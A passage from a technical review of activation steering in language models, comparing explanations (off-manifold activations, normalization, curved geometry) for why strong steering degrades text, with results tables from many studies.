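The curves often carry over to new questions, which shows that their shape is regular. The R² of −0.14 comes from a vector that hardly worked, raising accuracy on the psychopathy questions only from 50% to 53%. If its preference curve was also nearly flat, there was little variation to explain, and a small offset between the two sets of questions could have made R² negative.

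A high R² is weak evidence for the cause of the curve, though. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers: a, β and b, plus three decay parameters for each sign of α. Requiring the two halves to meet at zero removes one. Many formulas with that much freedom could fit a smooth curve that rises and then flattens.

Xu and colleagues also never measure an activation's distance from the manifold. They assume that the manifold exists and that validity falls with distance from it, then infer the rate of the fall from the same output curves they want to explain. They acknowledge that activations may not lie near such a well-structured manifold in very large or diverse models.

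A stricter test would require one set of decay parameters to fit both curves, because preference and utility at any given strength depend on the same activation, which has only one distance from the manifold. The paper's equations instead give each its own decay function.

Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training method for steering vectors, and the resulting vectors outscored the others they tried in both models. But the training objective uses only the probabilities of the paired answers, so this result supports the separation of preference and utility more than it supports their claim about the manifold.

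### Normalization gives the same formula

Normalization can produce the same curve without a manifold. As before, let v have length 1, let r be the length of the activation and let c be its concept score. The steered activation has length √(r² + 2αrc + α²), which we can rewrite as

√((α + rc)² + r²(1 − c²)).

Suppose we steer just before the final normalization and that it is RMSNorm. The log-odds between two tokens are then a straight line in α divided by this length, or

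(aα + β) · (1 + (α + rc)² / (r²(1 − c²)))^(−1/2).

This is the preference formula of Xu and colleagues with α₀ = −rc, L = r²(1 − c²), p = ½ and b = 0. For an activation at right angles to v, D(α) becomes 1/√(1 + k²), the share of the original content that remains after normalization. The "validity" in the formula could therefore be simple dilution. In that case, α₀ would be the strength at which the activation is shortest, rather than the strength at which it meets a manifold.

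The match is exact only for a single pair of tokens and for steering at the end of the network. Xu and colleagues steer middle layers and combine the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so normalization would give their curves this form only approximately. Still, the formula should fit well if normalization alone causes the nonlinearity. The fitted exponent would favour the off-manifold explanation only if it differed clearly from one half. Xu and colleagues report how well the curves fit but not the exponents.

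### Where the explanations part at large strength

When α is very large, the preference term in the formula is proportional to α^(1 − 2p). As α increases further, the term grows in magnitude if p is below one half, levels off if p equals one half, and shrinks toward zero if p is above one half. The table shows these cases for a = 6, β = −4, L = 1 and b = 0, with strength in units of the activation's length, so the middle column continues the earlier normalization example.

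| k | Log-odds with p = ¼ | Log-odds with p = ½ (normalization) | Log-odds with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 25.9 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 59.6 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Up to k = 1, the three columns would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Beyond that, the log-odds keep growing if p is below one half. If p is above one half, they peak and fall back to b, so at extreme strengths the steering vector no longer affects the model's preference. Under normalization, they settle at a value determined by the steering vector.

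Steering strongly in both directions would make the contrast clearer. If p is above one half, the log-odds return to the same value b at both ends, whereas with RMSNorm they approach two values of equal size and opposite sign. The same test on utility wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because utility levels off under both.

The flat region that Xu and colleagues observed looks more like normalization, but it doesn't rule out a slow decay. With p = 0.6, increasing an already very strong push tenfold reduces the preference term by only 37%, which could look flat in a normal sweep.

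Bigelow and colleagues saw a drift towards 0.5 at large strengths, which could come from either a decay to log-odds of zero or normalization. Normalization would give the same average because an answer that ignores the question matches the persona half the time. Plotting the questions where "Yes" matches the persona separately from those where "No" does would show whether the model had lost its preference between the two answers or kept one that no longer depended on the question.

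### Measuring the distance from ordinary activations

Curve fits can't show whether strong steering damages text by pushing activations off the manifold, so some researchers have compared steered activations with ordinary ones directly. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) did this for three common interventions: moving activations along a difference of means, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping a learned part of one activation into another. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other, even where the intervention reliably produced the intended behaviour.

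Departing from the natural distribution is therefore common, but it isn't always harmful. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later computations ignore it. For a weight matrix W, that means a change δ for which

W(h + δ) = Wh.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the normal range of activations pernicious if it triggers computations that ordinary inputs don't, which can happen even when the output looks right. A push along the all-ones vector is harmless however far it moves the activation, because LayerNorm removes it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance from the manifold at the point of intervention grows in both cases, so distance alone can't show whether a departure is harmful.

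Any such measurement also needs a definition of the normal range. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reduces activations to their main directions of variation, then computes each activation's Mahalanobis distance from the average activation with the concept. This distance takes into account how much activations naturally vary in each direction, so a step of 2 counts as large where they usually vary by 0.5 but small where they vary by 10. An activation is in the normal range if its distance is below a set limit.

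A limit of this kind can miss some damage, because natural activations lie at some typical distance from their mean, and an activation can also be abnormal by being too close to it. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) applies a simpler version of the distance measure to models steered to generate more soluble proteins. As steering got stronger, the activations contracted towards the mean until they were indistinguishable from activations for random amino acid sequences.

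The damage in the protein model was gradual. At a strength of 0.2, confidence in the predicted structure had already fallen to 0.60, although predicted solubility had hardly changed. This result links an internal measure of abnormality to worse output, but it comes from a different kind of model, and the internal measure and the output could worsen together without one causing the other.

### Moving steered activations back

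A better test is to return a steered activation to the normal range and see whether the text improves. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. These models learn to turn noise into realistic examples of their training data. After adding a steering vector, the researchers mixed the activation half and half with noise and used a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. They aimed to keep the broad change in meaning and discard details that normal activations don't have.

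This improved the tradeoff between concept and fluency for 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 8B, and for persona vectors of three traits, including evil, in the instruction-tuned model. At the same fluency, the corrected activations produced more of the concept. Weaker effective steering couldn't explain this, because it would only have moved the result along the existing tradeoff.

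For positive sentiment in Llama 1B, the correction helped more when the diffusion model was trained with more compute, as expected if a more accurate model of normal activations makes the correction better. It helped most when the push was at least as long as the average activation (k ≥ 1), where the off-manifold explanation predicts the most damage.

These results are the best evidence for the off-manifold explanation, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and the output improves. But denoising presumably also brings the activation's length closer to normal, which could account for some of the benefit. Rescaling the steered activation without denoising it would be a useful control. Denoising also treats each token separately, so it can produce an activation that is normal in general but wrong for its context.

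The correction is also far from complete. Luo and colleagues compare evil answers from the two methods at strengths where both score only 34 out of 100 for fluency. Off-manifold activations may cause some of the damage from strong steering, but much of it remains after this attempt to remove them.

### Straight paths between points on a curve

Steering in a straight line can push an activation out of the normal range by moving it past the activations that express the concept most strongly. This can happen even if the manifold is flat, because normal activations cover only a limited part of it. If the manifold is curved, the line can also leave it between two normal activations. Most research on curved geometry concerns this second case, so it is more relevant to intermediate strengths than to very large ones.

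In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) chose concepts whose structure is known. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. Earlier work had shown that activations for the days of the week form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Activations for letters and ages form open curves.

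For each concept, they recorded activations at layer 28, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages. To move from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve, and compared the results with those from 50 points on the straight line between the same two averages. The straight path is ordinary difference-of-means steering from the average Tuesday activation, with α running from 0 to 1.

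If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of that straight line would be only 0.22 radii from the centre and about 0.81 radii from the nearest days, Wednesday and Thursday. Neighbouring days are only slightly further apart, at 0.87 radii, so the midpoint wouldn't be close to any day.

Steering along the curve moved the model's most likely answer through the days in order. When steering followed the straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any of the days.

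To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered probabilities for the possible answers and added up each path's distance from that curve. The table also shows how well distances between outputs correlate with distances between activations, measured along the fitted curve or in a straight line.

| Concept | Departure from natural outputs, curved path | Departure from natural outputs, straight path | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line |
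|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, the straight path departed from natural outputs 2.8 times as much as the curved one. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. This supports the idea that the curve affects behaviour and isn't just a convenient way to draw the averages.

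They found similar patterns when a model learned from its prompt where arbitrary words were placed on a grid, and in a small video model that predicts a car's movement. In the video model, straight paths through activation space produced blurred or ambiguous cars partway between two positions.

These experiments show that pushing an activation in a straight line can give unnatural results well before it reaches the target. This could make behaviour change abruptly at an intermediate strength, even if the later layers have no threshold. But every path ends at a normal average activation, so the experiments don't test pushes beyond that point, which usually cause the incoherent text. They also measure only the effect on the next token, so they can't show how an unnatural activation affects a whole response.

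The fitted curve isn't necessarily the model's true manifold either. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks with a method that learns its paths from changes in the output, without knowing the order of the answers. Its paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the baselines did for weekdays (12 times closer) and months (2.4 times), but they did worse than the baselines for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues argue that a low-dimensional approximation can be useful, based on a few hundred facts per task and about 21 phrasings of each, but they explicitly don't claim that a smooth manifold exists.

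### From weekdays to personality traits

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, argue that curved geometry also makes steering in a straight line fail for traits such as power-seeking. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them, then used the networks to estimate the distance along the manifold between the activations in each of 500 pairs per concept. The ratio of this distance to the straight-line distance often differed from 1, which they take as evidence against a flat activation space.

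The main text, however, defines the ratio using the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates, which can have a different scale from the activations. If the network reconstructed the activations by multiplying its coordinates by 3, every ratio would be 3 even though the space was flat. So a ratio other than 1 does not by itself show curvature.

Raval and colleagues also tested steering on artificial data lying on spheres of varied curvature κ. Straight and curved steering performed similarly below κ = 2, while straight steering failed badly above about κ = 8. But each sphere's radius was 10/κ, so a push of a given length was 100 times as large relative to the radius at κ = 10 as at κ = 0.1. This difference may explain some of the failure.

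Their steering method gives each activation new coordinates that include products of its entries. It takes a straight step in those coordinates and converts the result back, so the path through activation space is curved. They compared this method with difference-of-means steering in two small models. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, and the last four show the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

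| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
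| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method did better on most two-option questions, but not consistently in open-ended text. In Llama, straight steering was better for three of the four open-ended traits, and by a wide margin for rudeness. Curvature may not explain the curved method's better results, because the method also varies the length and direction of the push from one activation to the next. The comparison measured how far behaviour moved, not whether the text stayed coherent, so it provides little evidence about the damage from strong steering.

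In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) studied about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They represented each persona by its average activation over 40 questions, minus the average without a persona. They estimated that these points lie on a surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. To move from one persona to another, they linked neighbouring personas into a network and followed the shortest route through it, so that the intermediate points stayed close to known personas.

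For pairs where this route differed most from a straight line, Llama's answers at intermediate points scored 0.72 for consistency on the curved route and 0.58 on the straight one. Personality scores also changed more steadily on the curved route. Human raters gave the curved method 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight one 3.41. For pairs where the two routes nearly coincided, the methods performed about equally well, as one would expect if the shape of the surface mattered.

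These results extend the advantage of curved paths from weekdays to whole personas. The human ratings are better evidence of quality than the consistency score, which measures only how similar the answers are to one another and so could be high for repetitive text. Like the weekday experiments, *PersonaManifold* tests blends of two normal endpoints rather than increasingly strong expressions of one trait.

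The weekday method is harder to apply to a trait such as honesty. Weekdays have a known order, and researchers can read each answer from a single token. Researchers have no agreed sequence of states between honesty and dishonesty, and the difference may appear only over a whole response. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested for similar reasons, and suggest that such concepts may involve several geometric structures at once.

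The activations for a trait could also lie on a nearly flat surface over the range that matters for ordinary steering. Bigelow and colleagues found nearly straight lines in log-odds for their personas at moderate strengths, which suggests such a surface but doesn't prove it, because log-odds describe the output rather than the activations. A test of whether curvature contributes to the damage from strong steering would have to extend both a straight and a curved path beyond the normal range of one trait. It would also have to keep the activations the same length on both paths, so that normalization couldn't explain any difference in damage.

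## Experiments that rotate, rescale or adapt the push

Adding αv changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and it rotates some tokens' activations much further than others. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the same vector and changing only how they apply it. For example, if the text degrades less when only the length changes, the direction can't be the sole cause of the damage.

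### Six ways to apply one vector

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the most systematic comparison of this kind. In each of seven models, they built difference-of-means vectors from 256 pairs of completions per dataset. The four datasets were TruthfulQA (truthfulness), CivilComments (toxicity), and SST-2 and IMDB (sentiment of film reviews). They scaled each vector v to length 1 and applied it at every token.

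As before, let r be the activation's length, c its concept score and u the unit vector at right angles to v that carries the rest of its content, so that h = r(c·v + √(1 − c²)·u). They compared six operations:

| Operation | Steered activation | Keeps the original length | Same concept score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αv | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | r(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ | Yes | No |
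| Matched addition | h + αv, with α set for each token to reach the score t | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | r(t·v + √(1 − t²)·u) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | r(cos θ′·v + sin θ′·u), with θ′ = θ − Δ | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical steering | βr(t·v + √(1 − t²)·u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

In the fixed rotation, θ is the angle between h and v, and Δ is the same for every token unless that would rotate h past v, in which case the rotation stops at v. Aparin and Gaintseva compared the methods at concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the operations that don't set each token's score, they searched for the α or Δ that produced the desired score on average. They measured the target behaviour, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

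Matched addition and spherical steering turn an activation to the same direction, but matched addition also lengthens it by a factor of √(1 − c²)/√(1 − t²). For an activation that starts at right angles to v, this factor is 1.05 at a score of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7.

The extra length shouldn't change the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva's classifiers could identify concepts from direction but barely from length in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, including those with Gemma-2-9B-it. Accuracy from length alone ranged from 45% to 58%.

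### What 20% more length does

Scaled spherical steering isolates the effect of length, because β changes nothing else. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets:

| Concept score | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
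| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a score of 0.7, the longest activations had the lowest perplexity in every comparison, but that perplexity was still more than 80 times normal, so the 1.8-fold improvement has little practical value. The target behaviour was also past its best point. With β = 1, steering improved the task metric by 6.7 percentage points at a score of 0.5 but by only 3.5 at 0.7.

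Perplexity also exaggerates how much length helps and how abruptly the damage grows. The logarithm of a perplexity ratio is the increase in cross-entropy, which for β = 1 is about 0.1, 0.5, 2.1 and 5.0 at the four scores. Raising the score from 0.3 to 0.7 takes about 3.1 times the relative strength and multiplies the increase in cross-entropy by about 9.4, close to the square of 3.1. So the damage roughly follows the quadratic law that the simplified models predict for small pushes, although these pushes are not small and the averages could hide sharp thresholds in individual models. Measured by cross-entropy, lengthening the activation by 20% removes only about 12% of the damage at scores of 0.5 and 0.7.

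### Why a longer activation has no extra capacity

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the improvement to extra capacity, but normalization removes the extra length from the input to each later block. The extra length then has an effect only through the skip connection, and we can calculate that effect exactly.

Let x be the steered activation and f(Norm(x)) the output that the next block adds to it. Since Norm(βx) = Norm(x), lengthening the activation gives

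βx + f(Norm(βx)) = β · (x + f(Norm(x))/β).

The next normalization removes the β in front of the bracket, and the same happens at every later block. The model therefore makes the same predictions as if the activation had kept its original length and every later block had added only 1/β of its usual output at that token, or 83% for β = 1.2. The equivalence is exact except for the tiny constant in the normalization formula.

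The improvement therefore means that a strongly turned activation gives better text when the later layers add less to it. The table's first row also fits this explanation, because at a score of 0.1 the later layers receive almost normal input and weakening them makes perplexity slightly worse.

The result is evidence that some of the damage from strong steering comes from how the later layers respond. It doesn't show why they respond badly. They might be receiving activations outside their usual range, or counteracting the change that steering made.

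Another experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva is evidence against a simple version of the off-manifold explanation. They kept the length and concept score fixed and rotated only the remaining content, u. Rotating u by 0.2 radians (11°) raised perplexity by about 22% on average. The increase was 15% to 21% when the rotation was towards a random direction, but 32% to 43% when it was towards a direction in which activations naturally vary a lot. If damage depended on how unusual an activation was, rotating towards those high-variance directions should have done less harm, because activations already differ there. The greater harm suggests that damage depends more on whether a change affects information that later layers use. Each of these figures comes from only two combinations of model and dataset.

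### Why restoring the length matters in only one comparison

By the same argument, restoring an activation's length after plain addition should make the text worse, because it strengthens the later layers' outputs relative to the stream. The increase is 40% for an activation at right angles to v and a concept score of 0.7. Two comparisons test this with methods that differ only in the activation's length. Plain and rescaled addition gave similar results at every strength, but matched addition had much lower perplexity than spherical steering at high scores and kept more of the model's accuracy on MMLU.

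Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that both length and the spread of concept scores across tokens matter. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain why length matters in one case and not in the other.

The answer may lie in the unusually long first token of Llama and Qwen models. Many attention heads attend to this token by default when they have nothing better to retrieve. Suppose it is 100 times as long as an ordinary token's activation, and that both start at right angles to v. The table shows what happens when the average concept score is about 0.7:

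| Operation | Turn of an ordinary token | Turn of the first token | Weakens later outputs at ordinary tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 44° | 0.6° | Yes | Lower |
| Rescaled addition | 44° | 0.6° | No | Lower |
| Matched addition | 44° | 44° | Yes | Lower |
| Spherical steering | 44° | 44° | No | Much higher |
| Fixed rotation | 44° | 44° | No | Much higher |

Perplexity is much higher only where the operation turns the first token and doesn't weaken the later outputs, possibly because turning the first token disrupts attention at every token after it. Later attention blocks would then add harmful outputs throughout the text, and weakening those outputs would help a great deal. If the first token barely turns, there is less harm to reduce, so the length hardly matters.

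This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered. If it is right, the gap between matched addition and spherical steering should shrink. The gap should also be small in models such as OLMo-2, where the first token's activation is only about twice the normal length.

### The case for preserving the length

Several groups recommend keeping the activation's length fixed. Vu and Nguyen argue that normalization removes the length anyway, but this holds only for the next block's input. Spherical Steering, the published method behind the fourth operation in the comparison, preserves the length to protect text quality. Selective Steering, another method from 2026, preserves the length and also selects which layers to steer.

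*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* finds that the lengths of last-token activations at a given layer vary by only 2.5% to 7.3% in its four main models. The paper therefore treats activations as points on a sphere and restores each one's original length after steering.

Its method, COBRAS, compares the current activation with stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour. It takes several short steps along the sphere, towards nearby desired examples and away from undesired ones, and recalculates the direction after each step. The total distance depends on how well the activation already matches the desired behaviour, through the factor

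s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ · cos(h, μ))),

where μ is the direction from the undesired average to the desired one, and κ sets how sharply the factor changes. With κ = 2, an activation with a cosine of −0.5 gets a factor of 0.88, and one with a cosine of 0.5 gets 0.12. A second factor reduces steering for prompts that don't resemble the stored examples.

The paper compares COBRAS with plain addition, Spherical Steering and other methods. In the detoxification test, lower is better for both toxicity and perplexity:

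| Model | Measure | No steering | Addition | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Toxicity | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| | Perplexity | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Toxicity | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| | Perplexity | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| | Perplexity | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 20.1 |
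| Qwen2.5-7B | Toxicity | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.114 |
| | Perplexity | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 23.8 |

COBRAS does well, but the table doesn't show that preserving the length is the reason. In Qwen, Spherical Steering and COBRAS both preserve the length and reach similar toxicity, but perplexity is 68.5 with Spherical Steering and 23.8 with COBRAS. Addition has the highest perplexity of the three methods only in Falcon, where it also reduces toxicity the most, so it may simply have been the strongest intervention there.

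The paper also reports that COBRAS performs worse on both the target task and unrelated tasks if it treats activation space as flat instead of spherical. That change alters both the direction and the length of each step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

These results are compatible with those of Aparin and Gaintseva. COBRAS steers only from the last prompt token onwards, so in an ordinary prompt it never rotates the first token's long activation. It also reduces the step for activations that already match the desired behaviour, which may keep the angles moderate. At concept scores of 0.3 or less, length had almost no effect even in the experiments that favour longer activations. COBRAS's main tests also don't include Gemma-2-9B-it, where lengths vary too much for activations to lie near one sphere. So preserving the length seems harmless for small rotations but risky for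 large ones applied to every token.

### Steering to a target instead of by a fixed amount

A fixed push moves every activation equally far along v, including those that already express the desired behaviour. Some methods measure each activation's position first. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compare two such methods with a fixed coefficient. Both use a classifier trained on responses with and without a trait. The classifier provides a unit direction v and a boundary m, and the projection ρ = h·v shows which side of the boundary an activation is on. Activations above the boundary stay as they are. The two methods treat the rest differently:

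- Target projection: h → h + (s − ρ)v, which puts the activation at a fixed target s. The target is the average for responses with the trait plus α standard deviations.
- Mirror projection: h → h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which at α = 1 reflects the activation across the boundary.

In an example with a boundary at 0, a target of 6, and three tokens with projections of −4, −1 and 3, a fixed push of 5 moves the tokens to 1, 4 and 8. Target projection moves the first two to 6, and mirror projection moves them to 4 and 1. Both methods leave the third at 3. Target projection also creates a threshold of its own, because a token just below the boundary jumps to 6 while one just above it does not move.

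Herbster and colleagues gave each model a system prompt that told it to be dishonest, dismissive or toxic, then tried to restore the opposite trait by steering. A judge model scored the trait and the coherence of each response from 0 to 100. These are the best results for Qwen3.6-27B, steered at layer 32 of 64, with coherence in brackets:

| Condition | Honesty | Compassion | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
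| Good system prompt, no steering | 94 (95) | 83 (95) | 92 (94) |
| Bad system prompt, no steering | 31 (94) | 20 (91) | 21 (91) |
| Fixed coefficient | 80 (93) | 71 (95) | 86 (92) |
| Target projection | 66 (92) | 77 (95) | 92 (94) |
| Mirror projection | 54 (93) | 78 (95) | 93 (95) |

The adaptive methods did better on compassion and toxicity, but the fixed coefficient was clearly better on honesty. One reason may be that honest and dishonest activations overlap more in this model, so the boundary misclassifies more tokens and the adaptive methods skip some they should steer. The range of strengths tested may also have affected the ranking. On honesty, all three methods did best at the highest strength tried, so any of them might have done better at higher strengths.

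Coherence hardly differed at these settings. The adaptive methods had the advantage over the whole range of strengths because their text stayed coherent throughout, whereas the fixed coefficient produced incoherent text at the upper end.

The adaptive methods differ mainly in giving many tokens no push, so this doesn't mean that they make a strong push less harmful. The clearest evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B, where Herbster and colleagues applied the non-toxicity vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge compared the answers with those of the unsteered model, so a win rate of 0.5 means no loss of quality. With the fixed coefficient, the win rate was 0.37 at α = 1, 0.06 at 3 and 0.01 at 4. With target projection, it stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 at every strength, presumably because most activations on ordinary prompts were already above the boundary.

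With honesty steering in the same model, however, activations on neutral prompts fell around or below the boundary, so target projection pushed them too. MMLU accuracy dropped by about 16 points, slightly more than with the fixed coefficient. In Qwen, the same method lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Part of the apparent harm from strong steering therefore comes from moving activations that didn't need to move.

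The effect also depended on which tokens were steered. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response and not the prompt, honesty in Qwen fell from 80 to 45 with the fixed coefficient and from 66 to 47 with target projection. The model could still attend to the dishonest instruction in the unsteered prompt. This supports the idea that later layers can restore the original behaviour using other tokens, which would make a weak push look ineffective even if it moved each steered activation far enough.

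The effects of steering can also compound as the model reads its own steered text. In ten-turn conversations with Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed compassion vector, even at constant strength. It did not rise under mirror projection. A sweep that scores only short, single responses could therefore overestimate the strength at which damage begins.

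### Clamping and other guards

Clamping sets an activation's component along the steering direction to a chosen value, regardless of its previous value. It resembles target projection without the boundary, so it also lowers components that are already above the target. If a feature has a value of 4 at one token and 0 at another, adding 10 gives 14 and 10, while clamping to 10 gives 10 at both.

The Eiffel Tower experiment compared addition with clamping at the best coefficient. One reason to try clamping was that addition might push the feature too high where earlier mentions of the tower had already activated it. Clamping made the tower appear more often but did not improve fluency, which suggests that these overshoots were not an important cause of the broken text.

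The proposed explanation is that the model activates other features that suppress the concept, and clamping counteracts them. No one has looked for such features in that experiment. AxBench found clamping less effective than addition in Gemma models, so the benefit of clamping may depend on the model or the concept.

A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens made the text more fluent and less repetitive without making the tower appear less often. The activations still received the same kind of push, so part of the collapse at high strength must arise during generation, when one repeated word makes the next repetition more likely.

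This complicates the evidence from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, who combine three guards against incoherent text:

1. After adding the vector, they rescale the activation to its original length.
2. They limit its projection onto the steering direction to between 0 and 40.
3. They penalize tokens that the model has already generated.

When Gemma-2-2B was steered to reduce toxicity, the three guards together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping activations on their natural manifold. But they switched all three guards on and off together, and the third, the repetition penalty, doesn't change the activations. Given the Eiffel Tower result, that penalty could account for much of the gain. The comparison of plain and rescaled addition also suggests that the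 first guard contributes little by itself.

The second guard, a limit on the projection, can weaken the steering, although Eshraghi and colleagues say that they apply the steering identically with and without the guards. In the same model, they used a strength of 35 to make text sadder. An activation that starts with a projection of 15 would reach the limit after moving only 25. A weaker effective push would lower perplexity even if the manifold had no effect.

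### Steering fewer tokens instead of steering harder

The main experiment in *A Coin Flip Per Token* separates two kinds of dose that a coefficient sweep combines. Instead of changing α, Eshraghi and colleagues kept it fixed and steered each token with probability p. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
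| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Both effects are nonlinear. As more tokens were steered, the effect on toxicity grew more slowly, while the effect on fear grew faster. Steering about half of the tokens gave 90% of the effect of steering 87% of them for toxicity, but only 43% for fear.

Every steered token receives a push of the same strength, so saturation of the push at individual tokens can't produce these curves. Both scores are probabilities that a classifier assigns to a whole response, so they have to level off near their limits. Toxicity can't fall below zero, while fear starts near zero and has room to rise. The text also feeds back on itself, since one frightening sentence makes the next more likely. Later tokens can attend to several steered ones, so some of the nonlinearity could still arise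 inside the later layers.

Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. The best strength tended to be higher when fewer tokens were steered, so steering more tokens and pushing harder can partly substitute for each other. A reported threshold in α therefore applies only to the share of tokens steered in that experiment.

### Choosing a strength

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that a good strength is high enough to make the concept's tokens likely, but low enough that the probability isn't concentrated on a few of them. In the earlier four-word example, a strength near 3 meets both conditions. At 1 the joy words are still unlikely, and at 5 "ecstatic" has mostly displaced "happy".

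The right strength also depends on the prompt. If another prompt made both joy words ten times as likely before steering, the strength at which "happy" peaks would fall from about 2.5 to about 1.6. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering strength should vary with the prompt.

Researchers usually run a sweep to look for a range that meets similar conditions. Herbster and colleagues look for the setting that produces the strongest trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. Eshraghi and colleagues increase α until perplexity and repetition begin to rise sharply, then choose a value just below that point. On the same three tasks, they chose 2 to 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma-2-2B, so a strength found in one model is almost no help in choosing one for another.

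Aparin and Gaintseva propose choosing an angle and a length instead of a coefficient. Angles are easier to compare because they don't depend on how long a model's activations are. But forcing every token to the same angle made their high-strength results fragile. Their calibrated version of plain addition avoids this problem. It uses a single α, chosen so that the average activation reaches a given concept score, and leaves unusually long activations almost where they were.
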